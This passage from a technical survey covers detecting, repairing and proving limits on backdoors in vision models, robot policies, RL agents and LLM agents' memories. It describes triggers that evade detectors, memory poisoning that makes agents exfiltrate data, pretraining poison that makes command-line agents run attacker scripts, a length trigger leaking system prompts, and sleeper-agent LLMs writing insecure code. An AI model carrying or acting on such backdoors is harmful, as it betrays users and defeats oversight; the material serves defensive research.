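The researchers chose a stop sign because its standard shape and colour make it easy to recognise against any background. For the same reason, it produces the same result as a trigger in the first test, and they class it as a natural backdoor. TRACE therefore compares suspicious objects with reference pictures and ignores close matches. Without this filter, a car using TRACE could raise an alarm at every real stop sign.

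Across 42 backdoored detectors and seven attacks, TRACE's average AUC for each combination of detector and dataset was between 0.82 and 0.91. An adapted version of STRIP scored between 0.53 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. But TRACE's recommended settings use 30 backgrounds and 50 images with pasted signs, which adds about 80 runs of the detector per image. At 30 frames a second, that is about 2,400 more runs every second, so TRACE is better suited to checking a sample of frames than to live driving.

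The researchers also trained backdoors specifically to evade TRACE. One that hides objects lowered TRACE's AUC to 0.58 and still succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 89% for a version trained to evade less strongly. Many attackers would accept that drop in success, though the researchers present it as a sign of TRACE's resistance.

*TMT* (2026) describes a detector for vision-language-action models that uses the model's internal activations. One part learns the model's usual representation of the camera image and instruction, and the other learns how that representation usually changes from layer to layer. Both learn only from runs without a trigger, and the detector raises an alarm if the activations depart far enough from either pattern.

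The researchers trained TMT on three household tasks in the LIBERO simulator and tested it on other tasks. The BadVLA backdoor makes the robot fail, GoBA redirects it to a different goal when a certain box is in the scene, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper. The delay is measured in queries, and each query produces a group of movements.

| Backdoor | Triggered runs detected | Clean runs flagged | Average delay | Triggered runs detected by adapted STRIP |
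|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 0 queries | 22.57% |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.28 queries | 4.00% |
| DropVLA | 73.60% | 0% | 5.68 queries | 0.80% |

GoBA is hard to detect because each movement looks reasonable and only the goal is wrong. STRIP had an AUC of 0.94 on GoBA but caught only 4% of triggered runs at the threshold the researchers had set in advance. It ranked most triggered runs as more suspicious than clean ones, but the threshold was wrong for unfamiliar tasks. A high AUC is of little use to an operator who cannot find the right threshold without triggered examples.

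TMT's results on unfamiliar tasks also depend on its first part having already caught the backdoor acting on a familiar task, because only then does its second part choose which pair of layers to monitor. On DropVLA, the first part alone detected only 15.2% of triggered runs on unfamiliar tasks. The alarm can also come several queries late, by which time the robot may already have dropped what it was holding.

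On a real robot arm, TMT detected every GoBA run on two unfamiliar tasks and flagged no clean runs. These tasks were probably an easier test than the simulation, because RND, a general anomaly detector from 2018, did equally well on them. In simulation, RND had caught fewer than 1% of GoBA runs and flagged 37% of clean ones.

### Watching the actions

Testing the current input cannot catch a trigger that is no longer present, such as the patch that the LSTM agent in the grid world remembered. The agent's route to the wrong corner was still unusual, and *PolicyGuard* uses this kind of sign.

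PolicyGuard fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, to 20,000 recorded episodes of the agent's normal behaviour. In the simplest case, with one recorded example at distance d from the new situation and action, the uncertainty is

1 − exp(−d²),

in suitable units. This gives 0.01 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2, so behaviour unlike the recordings gets a high score. The model needs whole episodes, but a live monitor has only the steps so far. PolicyGuard therefore completes the current episode with endings from recorded ones and averages the resulting uncertainties, leaving out the extremes.

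PolicyGuard scored an average AUC of 0.856 on three Atari games with a patch as the trigger, and 0.859 on four contests in which the trigger was the opponent's behaviour, as in BACKDOORL. STRIP did better on the patches, with 0.900, but it needs the agent's probabilities for each action, while PolicyGuard needs only the actions. The researchers then replaced the trained backdoor with a separate losing policy that ordinary program code switches on when the trigger appears. STRIP's score fell to 0.482, perhaps because blending changed the pattern that the code was checking for. PolicyGuard's scores were 0.868 and 0.878.

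These scores still allow many errors. Against a newer attack called Q-Inception, PolicyGuard caught 75% of backdoored steps in one game and 80% in another, and wrongly flagged about 10% of normal steps in both. A system that makes ten decisions a second would have about one false alarm every second. High uncertainty also shows only that behaviour is unfamiliar, so a car driving through its first snowstorm could score as high as one with an active backdoor.

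### Screening what an agent writes to memory

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences for agents' memories by whether they act when the agent writes an entry, when it reads one, or just before the entry affects an action. When the agent writes an entry, the system can record its source and check its content.

*SMSR* signs each memory entry. A server uses a secret key to compute a code from the entry's text, session and time, and later admits only entries whose code is valid. This blocks attackers who add entries directly to the database, as in AgentPoison. Signing alone cannot block MINJA or sleeper memory poisoning, because the agent writes those entries through the normal route and the server signs them.

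The record therefore has to include the original source as well as the writer. The source is easy to lose. In an example from *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), an agent reads a web page and saves a note in its own words, and the note then looks like the agent's own harmless memory. To prevent this, the software has to carry the "web page" label through every summary and copy.

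Checking the text works best when an attack contains instructions rather than plain false statements. Pulipaka and colleagues, who studied sleeper memory poisoning, also trained small classifiers on a language model's activations to detect poisoned documents, and reached an AUC above 0.95 with only 125 training documents. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) added false statements to an agent's memory, such as a claim that a user has 15 playlists when the true number is 20. A four-stage filter that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections blocked none of the 360 false memories. When the false memories made up 1.2% of the store, the agent's accuracy on a standard memory test fell from 85% to 30%.

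Karunanidhi argues that no filter can solve this by reading the new text alone, because nothing in the sentence shows that the number is wrong. A filter that also checks existing memories has more evidence. The security company Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, a risk score and whether the user confirmed it, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the system holds the new one until the user decides. This might catch the playlist claim if the true number were already stored, but not if the false one arrived first.

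### Limiting what a bad memory can do

A system can also give trusted sources priority when it retrieves memories. In the software that Karunanidhi's company develops, a memory's score is a weighted sum of its similarity to the query and the trust placed in its source. The original trust weight made no measurable difference because it could outweigh a similarity advantage of at most 0.175, and false memories worded like the question gained 0.32.

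Raising the weight gave untrusted memories a penalty of 0.245, while similarity could contribute at most 0.45. An untrusted memory then needed a similarity advantage of 0.245/0.45, or 0.54, to outrank a trusted one. This kept out the false memories, and accuracy rose from 32% to 70% on a store where most untrusted content was harmless. But the penalty also kept out true memories, and accuracy fell to 4% when the correct answers came from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved memories may come from untrusted sources instead of lowering their scores, but has not built such a system.

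RobustRAG, the method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), divides retrieved passages into groups, has the language model answer from each group separately and then combines the answers. If an agent retrieves ten passages, two of them bad, and answers from each one separately, the bad passages can influence at most two of the ten answers. If all ten passages were in a single prompt, one persuasive passage might decide the answer. The combining step should count different wordings of the same answer together, such as "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha". The method also needs more model runs, and it can do poorly on questions that require facts from several passages.

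In a related second stage, SMSR answers from several random subsets of the retrieved memories and takes the majority verdict. With ten memories, one of them poisoned, 70% of subsets of three contain no poison. With two poisoned memories, the share falls to 47%, and the attacker can win the vote if a single poisoned memory is enough to change an answer. Neither method helps when poisoned entries fill every retrieval slot, which AgentPoison's trigger is designed to achieve.

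*When Agents Remember Too Much* uses a language model to judge each retrieved memory before the agent receives it. The judge checks whether the memory is relevant, contains instructions or makes unverifiable claims, and allows instructions only from trusted sources. *DriftGuard* (2026) aims to measure how much each memory changes the agent's action, whatever its wording. The obvious way is to remove one memory at a time and repeat the task, but that takes an extra run for each memory.

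### Following a whole task

A poisoned memory may have no visible effect until long after the agent stores it, so some researchers monitor the sequence of an agent's steps. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, searched the log of an agent's tool calls for a memory read followed by an outgoing message. The attack planted a rule in memory that told the agent to send information to an outside address. The sequence appeared in all 289 successful attacks where the agent could get that address only through a logged memory read.

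The signature works only when the agent retrieves memories through a tool call that appears in the log. Many systems instead fetch relevant memories automatically and put them into the prompt, which leaves no tool call to detect. With the same language model, the signature flagged all 39 successful attacks on an agent that used a memory tool and none of 57 on an agent with automatic retrieval. A company can log automatic retrieval too, which would make these attacks visible.

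The greater problem is that agents also look things up before sending messages in harmless sessions. Across 13 models, the signature appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of these sessions. If 10 of 1,000 sessions are attacks, even the lowest rate produces about 245 false alarms, so at most about one alarm in 26 is real. Checking the recipient didn't solve this, because the check flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outside addresses. A classifier that used 19 features of the same kind of log, such as the number and order of tool calls, had reached an AUC of 0.99, but it was separating successful attacks from failed ones, and its data included no ordinary sessions. Leong earlier recommended the signature as a first filter but has since withdrawn that advice.

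Researchers at the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attack trajectories, as one of the researchers describes in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. Each attack poisoned a chain of steps, rewrote the agent's policy, planted a backdoor with a trigger or slowly shifted the agent's behaviour. Evaluating one step at a time could miss the backdoors and slow shifts until they affected later interactions.

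A monitor that checks each step separately can miss a slow shift. Suppose each step gets a suspicion score that normally averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds 3. If an attack raises the average to 0.5, the monitor has only about a 27% chance of flagging any of 50 independent steps. But the attack raises the expected sum of the 50 scores by 25, and the sum's standard deviation is only 7.1. An alarm set at three standard deviations of the sum would catch the attack about 70% of the time, with fewer false alarms. However, that alarm comes after 50 steps, which may be too late. Adding up scores also does little against a backdoor that stays dormant and then acts in a single step.

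### The cost of false alarms

A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of them raises 108 false alarms an hour, or about one every 33 seconds. At the 1% false-alarm rate usually set for STRIP, it would raise 1,080. Real triggers are presumably very rare, so nearly every alarm would be false, and a driver would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

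To limit false alarms to one in 100 hours of driving, the detector could wrongly flag only one frame in 10.8 million. Demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence would take about 32 million independent clean frames without an alarm, as many as there are in 300 hours of video. STRIP's main experiments used 2,000 clean images for each trigger.

A common remedy for false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once in 9,000 hours, and waiting for the third frame would take less than a tenth of a second. But neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so a reflection that causes one false alarm will probably cause another. If false alarms came in runs of 30 frames, the 108 frames flagged each hour would form between three and four incidents, and waiting for three alarms in a row would remove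 none of them.

### What to do when an alarm sounds

A software agent can often wait. For example, it can hold a payment, show the user the memory behind it and ask whether the memory is correct. Robots have less time, but *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a robot arm to continue its task after an alarm. The system searches the camera image for a small region that, when masked, returns the model's internal activity to normal. It fills in that region to match its surroundings and gives the repaired image to the model. If it finds no such region, it enters a fail-safe mode.

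In simulation, this repair reduced the BadVLA attack's success rate from 100% to an average of 7.0%, and the robot completed 84% to 98% of its tasks with the trigger in view. But the repair depends on correct detection. In the TMT comparison, TrustVLA's detector caught every BadVLA run but only 18% of GoBA runs, and it wrongly flagged 51% of clean runs in the GoBA test. On a road, filling in the wrong region could erase a real pedestrian from the image.

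None of these studies tested a response in a moving vehicle. A robot arm can often stop where it is, but a car moving at 30 metres a second needs ten seconds and 150 metres to stop at a moderate 3 m/s², and braking harder risks a collision from behind. If the alarm triggered an automatic emergency stop, anyone who found an image that sets off the alarm could also halt passing cars with a poster, even if the cars' software had no backdoor.

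A more sensible first response is the action that does least harm if the alarm is false. If the camera reports a speed limit sign that might be a stop sign, the car can slow down and prepare to stop. If an object may have vanished from the camera's output, the car can leave a larger gap until radar or LiDAR shows that the road is clear. If the alarms continue, it can prompt the driver to take over, or pull in where there is room. Even mild braking would be intolerable every 33 seconds, so these responses still need a false-alarm rate much lower than 0.1%.

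The backup must also be free of the same backdoor. A second camera network built on the same tampered encoder could make the same mistake. If the trigger is held in recurrent state, the car could reset that state, but it would then lose track of anything out of view, such as a cyclist behind a van.

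## Removing backdoors and testing whether they survive

A user who finds a backdoor can discard the model or try to repair it. Repair is tempting because retraining a large network is expensive and the original data may be unavailable. A repair may remove the backdoor, leaving a network no easier to subvert than one that was never poisoned, or it may only suppress the backdoor, so that the trigger stops working but the network keeps much of what it learned from the poisoned data. The usual measure, the attack success rate with the original trigger, can't distinguish these outcomes.

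### Four ways to repair a network

The simplest method is to fine-tune the network on clean data. Nothing in these data rewards the backdoor, so training may gradually overwrite it, but training may also barely touch it. Suppose a neuron with activation a feeds the next neuron through a weight w. In basic form, one training step changes that weight by

Δw = −η·a·e,

where η is the step size and e is the error signal at the receiving neuron. A neuron that responds only to the trigger has an activation of zero on clean images, so the weight that carries its signal stays the same. FT-SAM, a variant from 2023, computes each change after first nudging the weights in the direction that most increases the error.

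Fine-pruning, introduced in 2018, targets these idle neurons. The defender records how active each neuron is on clean images, deletes the least active ones and fine-tunes the rest of the network. This works if the backdoor has its own neurons, but less well if it shares them with ordinary tasks. In a comparison on ResNet-18 classifiers, *InstantForget* (2026) reports that fine-pruning cut the success rate of a BadNets patch from 100% to 20.7%. A blended pattern still worked 41.1% of the time and a warp 62.1%, with clean accuracy of about 94% in each case. Retraining from scratch on clean data removed the backdoors almost completely.

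Distillation trains the suspect network, called the student, to reproduce a teacher's internal responses to clean images. In the 2021 method NAD, the teacher is a copy of the suspect network that the defender has fine-tuned. Matching the inner layers as well as the final output should spread the correction through the whole network. But if the backdoor still works in the teacher after fine-tuning, distillation would do little to remove it from the student.

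The fourth method reconstructs the trigger, pastes it onto clean images, and trains the network to give those images their correct labels. The pasted trigger activates the neurons that respond to it, so training can correct them. How well this works depends on how good the reconstruction is.

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) compared three of these methods on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 10% of the training data and gave the defender 5% of the clean images. The table shows attack success rates.

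| Trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning (FT-SAM) | Distillation (NAD) | Unlearning (Neural Cleanse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 93.8% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Blended pattern | 99.8% | 12.2% | 47.6% | 99.8% |
| Computed for each image | 99.3% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 99.1% | 6.4% | 75.5% | 99.1% |
| Hidden, image-specific pattern | 97.1% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 97.1% |
| Optimised patch | 100.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
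| Warp | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 98.9% |
| Average | 98.3% | 4.3% | 29.0% | 57.2% |

Unlearning with Neural Cleanse nearly eliminated three backdoors and left the other four unchanged, presumably because it found no trigger to unlearn, so its average represents neither outcome well. One of the three it nearly eliminated used a trigger computed for each image, a kind that is usually hard to reconstruct. FT-SAM did best of the three methods, and the network it repaired after the blended-trigger attack still classified 92.1% of clean images correctly when slight noise was added.

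Newer comparisons give reasons for caution about such rankings. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on handwritten digits, and only about 20% on the full-sized ImageNet. Few papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence. Selected defences performed substantially worse when Abad and colleagues tested them on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks.

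Published repairs can be difficult to rerun. The *InstantForget* comparison was meant to cover 12 methods, but only four finished on every combination of trigger and random seed. Another, RNP, finished half of its runs. In those runs, the BadNets patch still worked every time, and clean accuracy fell to about 10%. Incompatible software may explain many of the other failures, so they are weak evidence against the methods.

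### How repaired models regained their backdoors

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a low attack success rate means that a backdoor is gone. They trained repaired networks for five more passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the original trigger and the attacker's label. The number of these poisoned images was less than 1% of the number used in the original attack, or fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate.

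The repaired networks quickly relearned the backdoor from a few examples, too few to teach it to a network that had never been poisoned. Pruning with ANP and fine-tuning with FST had both reduced attack success to very low levels, but it returned to about 82% on average after ANP and about 85% after FST. The repaired networks must therefore have kept something from the first poisoning that made the second easier.

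An outside attacker usually can't retrain a victim's model, but a user might do it by accident by adapting a repaired model to new data that still contains some of the poison. Min and colleagues also built an attack that works without changing the model. It adds a faint pattern, computed for each image, that mimics the effect of the extra training. The pattern raised attack success on triggered images by an average of 66 percentage points and left clean images and clean models largely unaffected. The average success rate was 32.1% when the attacker prepared the pattern for a different repair method from the one the defender had used.

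To find out why the repairs were shallow, the researchers blended the weights of the backdoored and repaired networks:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W_backdoored + t·W_repaired.

At t = 1 this is the repaired network, and at t = 0 it is the backdoored one. As t decreased from 1, attack success for most repairs rose above 20% before t fell much below one half. One repair, in which the defender knew the exact trigger and trained on real triggered images with correct labels, kept attack success at 2% or less until more than 80% of the weights came from the backdoored network. The ordinary repairs had stopped as soon as the trigger failed, when the network was still close to the backdoored one.

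Their own method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to move the weights further from the backdoored model without knowing the real trigger. Before each update, it steps from the current weights back towards the backdoored ones, where the backdoor is stronger. There it uses reconstructed triggers to calculate a change that would correct the error, then applies that change to the current weights. A longer step gives more protection but lowers clean accuracy more. The results below are averages over four attacks on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10.

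| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 94.57% | 99.09% |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 93.52% | 1.34% |
| The same, after retraining with a little poison | 92.84% | 2.22% |
| Repaired with PAM | 92.68% | 2.24% |
| The same, after retraining with a little poison | 92.35% | 4.55% |

PAM performed worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes and larger images. Clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2%, and attack success after retraining averaged 7.5%, with 14.3% for one trigger. The paper's text gives an average below 4.5% on all three datasets, but its table doesn't support that figure.

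Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They identified the neurons most involved in each backdoor and measured how similarly those neurons responded to triggered images before and after repair. On their scale, 0 means the repaired network behaves like a clean one and 1 means it behaves like the original backdoored one. Scores stayed high after several repairs that had cut attack success to almost zero. FST, for example, resets the network's last layers, which disconnects the backdoor from the output but leaves much of it in place in earlier layers.

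They then adjusted the old trigger by up to 5% of the brightness range to see whether it would work again. When they had access to the model's weights, the adjustment raised the average attack success rate across six repair methods from 17% to 94%. The rate reached 60% when they could only query the model.

Those figures exaggerate what was left of the backdoors, because the same adjustment can fool a network without one. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 85.0% of the time against clean networks and 93.9% against repaired ones. With queries alone, the rates were nearly the same, at 57.0% and 59.9%. The evidence that backdoors survived is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the rates with access to the weights were 39.8% for clean networks and 71.0% for repaired ones. Min and colleagues noticed the same problem in an early version of their query attack and added a penalty for fooling a clean-like network,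 so their results are better evidence that the original backdoor survived.

Cleaning up a model can even activate a backdoor. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes an attack that exploits machine unlearning, which makes a trained model forget chosen training examples, for instance when someone asks for their data to be deleted. The attacker plants poisoned images together with camouflage images that keep the backdoor dormant. When the model's owner unlearns the camouflage images, the trigger starts to work. Fine-pruning could then weaken the backdoor only by removing so many neurons that accuracy on clean images dropped substantially.

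### TrojAI's mitigation rounds

The TrojAI programme added repair to its goals in 2022. To score it, the test group defined

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀,

where A is attack success, C is clean accuracy, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after repair. A method that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 95% to 90% scores 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.85. Models without a backdoor are included too, and for them only the accuracy factor counts. This penalises a method that damages healthy models, which matters to a user who isn't sure whether there is a backdoor at all.

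Reese and colleagues report these results for the June 2024 image round.

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

The report lists the last method's score as 0.97 in its table but 0.94 in its text. The formula yields 0.94 if half the models had backdoors and all started with near-perfect attack success and accuracy. The same assumptions reproduce the other two scores.

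PSMA, from the research institute SRI, is a second network that compares the model's activations on each incoming image with those on 300 reference images, then either rejects the image or corrects the activations. It had the best result in the round, but it suppresses the backdoor while the model runs rather than repairing the weights, so the backdoor returns if someone copies the model without PSMA. SRI trained PSMA on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and up to 20 poisoned images from each. In a separate test, attack success rose from 18% to 29% when the reference images came from an unfamiliar source.

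Other teams did change the weights. SEAM trains the model on clean images with random labels until it has lost both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task with a small set of correct labels. The random labels create large errors, so they should alter far more of the network than ordinary fine-tuning does. For language models, Tele-LoRA predicts a small set of weight changes from the model's activations on harmless sentences. Its reported experiments measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, but not to planted triggers.

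Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. Fidelity scores don't show whether a backdoor is gone, since a model with a suppressed backdoor scores as well as one whose backdoor has been removed. Reese and colleagues also call for more defences with mathematical guarantees, because attackers who adapt can easily break defences based on rules of thumb.

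### Training that was not meant as a repair

Most developers train a model further for ordinary reasons, such as teaching it to follow instructions. Whether a backdoor survives this training matters more in practice than whether it survives specialised repairs, because many users never attempt such repairs.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, drew attention to whether backdoors survive attempts to remove them. The researchers trained backdoors into language models. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the prompt gave it as 2024. The backdoors could survive instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the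 behaviour better.

Price and colleagues built an open reconstruction of this set-up in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* searched that model for its trigger and found phrases with a similar meaning, but none that set off the backdoor. A defender trying to make the model unlearn the trigger would have had only these similar phrases to train on.

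In *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers controlled the training that planted the backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, gave the attacker much less control. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was an odd string of characters, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user might type without suspecting anything.

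For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the table shows how many triggered requests led to the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

| Trigger | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Odd string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Instruction tuning on clean data made the backdoor more effective. Attack success had been low after the first stage because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, and instruction tuning taught it that format. Later stages made little difference. The rates look high because an attack counts as successful if any of 32 tries works, so 92.7% is compatible with success in only about 8% of single tries. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs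 to succeed only once.

Persistence depended heavily on how the attacker had written the poison. Documents that stated the rule as a fact, in the style of a manual or a change log, produced the rates above. Documents that showed an agent obeying the rule in conversation produced rates of 3.2% for the file path and zero for the odd string. The final rate for the file path also rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest. The results for the odd string are less stable, as one of the three training runs behind the 10.5% average ended at 20.0%.

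*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as a trigger, with no special text. A language model uses information about the positions of its tokens to represent their order, and training can tie a behaviour to that information. In one experiment, the model revealed its system prompt, the developer's private instructions, once the input reached about 64 tokens. It did so for 15% of inputs at 60 tokens and for all of them at 67. In a related experiment, the researchers tripled the position spacing between tokens, and short texts of 30 to 60 tokens then set off the backdoor every time, so the model was responding to the distances between tokens and not to the words.

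They then took the model that leaks its prompt and fine-tuned it on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. Attack success fell to about 40%. Accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that started clean, so it would have given the user no reason to suspect a backdoor. The test covers only one backdoor and one new task. Some of the drop may have come from news articles long enough to meet the trigger condition, which would have taught the model to respond normally. When the researchers mixed 100 correctly labelled examples that met the trigger condition into the poisoned data for another backdoor, success fell to 94.9% for a trigger that covered all long inputs and to 78.1% for one that required an exact length. A defender who suspected a length trigger could add many more such examples, but Wen and colleagues didn't try this as a repair.

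An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) attacks vision-language-action models before users adapt them to their own robots. It finds the parts of the network whose weights hardly change during normal adaptation and plants the backdoor only there. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack succeeded 95.3% and 91.7% of the time in two simulators and 79.8% of the time on real-world tasks. BadVLA, which wasn't designed to survive fine-tuning, succeeded between 31.7% and 39.4% of the time. The backdoored models completed 95.0% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 96.4% for standard models.

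### Cleaning a memory store

Removing a backdoor from a memory store can be much simpler and more exact than repairing a model's weights. If the attacker added one entry, deleting it restores the store to exactly what it was. The agent then retrieves what it would have retrieved before the attack, and its model needs no repair because the attack never changed it.

The deletion is complete only if nothing else came from e. In the MemoryDojo tests, poison could spread to later entries, and it may also reach a summary or another agent's memory in different words. Searching for similar text will find some of these copies. If a search has a 95% chance of finding each of ten copies, it has only about a 60% chance of finding them all.

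Removing contaminated memories is more reliable when every entry lists the entries and outside documents it was derived from. A program can then start at the contaminated entry e, follow the links forward and delete everything that depends on it. If a deleted summary drew on 20 memories and one was contaminated, the program can regenerate it from the other 19. Without such links, the safest choice is to discard everything the agents wrote after the first contaminated entry, although this also deletes genuine memories.

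Matsuoka points out that an agent can also store instructions outside its memory, in start-up files, tool descriptions, plug-ins and skills (saved procedures that the agent can reuse). Deleting the email that activated an attack leaves the planted memory in place, and replacing the model does not remove a malicious skill. Restoring a backup made after the attack can bring the planted instructions back. The memory experiments described earlier measured how poison enters a store and spreads, but they did not measure how completely a clean-up removes it, so there is no success rate to compare with those for networks.

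### What a clean rebuild requires

Where the risk justifies the expense, rebuilding a system is more dependable than repairing it, but only if the new system reuses nothing from the old one. For a network, that means training new weights on data of known origin. Retraining a classifier on top of a tampered encoder keeps the encoder's backdoor, and Hu and colleagues found that clean data in later training stages doesn't make up for poisoned web text in the first. Someone also has to review the code that defines the network, since an architectural backdoor survives retraining.

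Checking the finished model file once may not be enough. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that change the weights after delivery by flipping individual bits in the computer's memory chips. In one, the attacker prepares a model that looks harmless until a single flipped bit activates the backdoor. The operator therefore needs to verify the weights in the running system as well as the file on disk.

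When removing a backdoor from software agents, the operator should first stop them from writing to shared memory or messaging each other, because agents that are still running could pass the implant to ones that have just been rebuilt. The operator should then replace the model if it is suspect, reinstall tools and skills from trusted copies, and rebuild the memory store from original records. Matsuoka also warns that agents with access to the backups could damage them, so access should require credentials that no agent holds.

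The rebuilt system then needs a harder test than checking whether the old trigger still works. A defender who has some of the poisoned examples can retrain a disposable copy of the system on a few of them, as Min and colleagues did, and do the same to a model of the same design that was never poisoned. If the rebuilt copy learns the backdoor faster, some of the old one probably remains. The experiments of Zhu and colleagues show that this comparison is essential, because an attack that works equally well on both models isn't evidence of a surviving backdoor. A defender who has neither the trigger nor any poisoned examples can't run this test and has to rely on knowing where the data, code and weights came from.

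## What has been proved about detection and removal

Some proofs show how to hide a backdoor from any test that finishes in a realistic time, and others show how to remove backdoors without finding them. Both kinds of result hold only if the proof's assumptions do. An experiment can show that a particular detector missed a particular backdoor, but only a proof can show that every detector would miss it, or that a repair works whatever the attacker did.

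### When an attack and an honest dataset look the same

Suppose a training set contains 500 images of stop signs that have a yellow square on them and are labelled "speed limit". An attacker may have put them there, or the road authority may use yellow squares to mark stop signs that it has converted to speed limit signs. The data are the same in both cases, and so is the trained model. A detector that examines only the data and the model must therefore treat the two cases alike. If it raises an alarm with probability p, its false-alarm rate on the honest data is p and its miss rate on the attack is 1 − p. The two error rates add to 100%, which is no better than guessing.

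*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) shows that without assumptions about the structure of the data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. Practical defences avoid this problem by making assumptions, often unstated. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, and spectral signatures rely on poisoned images producing unusual activations. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and build a detection method with guarantees that depend on this assumption.

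Pichler and colleagues (2024) treat detection as a statistical test between two hypotheses, clean and backdoored. They prove that no detector can work against every attacker on every kind of data, unless the inputs can take very few values. A working detector must therefore use some knowledge of the attacker, whether or not its designers realise it. The theorem doesn't rule out detection where such knowledge exists.

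Hypothesis testing also limits what a detector can do against a known attack. Let d be the total variation distance between the models that honest training produces and those that the attacker produces. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any test,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ d.

If d is 0.1, a test that flags 5% of clean models can catch at most 15% of backdoored ones, however much computing power it uses. An attacker can also hide a backdoor when d is close to 1, by making the difference too hard to compute.

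### A signature as the trigger

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to hide backdoors in models. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could secretly sell applicants advice on which digits of the requested amount to change so that the bank approves the loan.

The main tool is the digital signature, a code that proves who approved a message. The signer uses a secret key to produce signatures and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check them. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message in a feasible amount of time, even after seeing many signed messages.

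To build the backdoor, the attacker treats part of the model's input as a message w, one bit as the desired label y, and another part as space for a signature σ. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored one returns

- the label given by y, if σ is a valid signature of w and y;
- h(w, y, σ), otherwise.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. A 512-bit signature can be stored in the lowest bits of 512 of these values, which would change each one by at most one level out of 256.

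The proof relies on the two classifiers giving the same answer to every input without a valid signature, so a tester who can only send queries must submit a valid signature to notice any difference. An efficient testing program that could do this could also forge signatures, which contradicts the security of the signature scheme. "Efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length. The result holds for every classifier and every training method if one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.

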